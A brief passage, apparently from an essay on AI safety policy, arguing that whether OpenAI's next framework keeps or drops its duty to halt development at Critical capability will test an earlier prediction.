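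The next version of OpenAI's framework will be a better test of the prediction. The prediction will look right if OpenAI drops the duty to halt. If OpenAI keeps the duty and also requires development to stop whenever it can't rule out Critical capability, that will be good evidence against the prediction.
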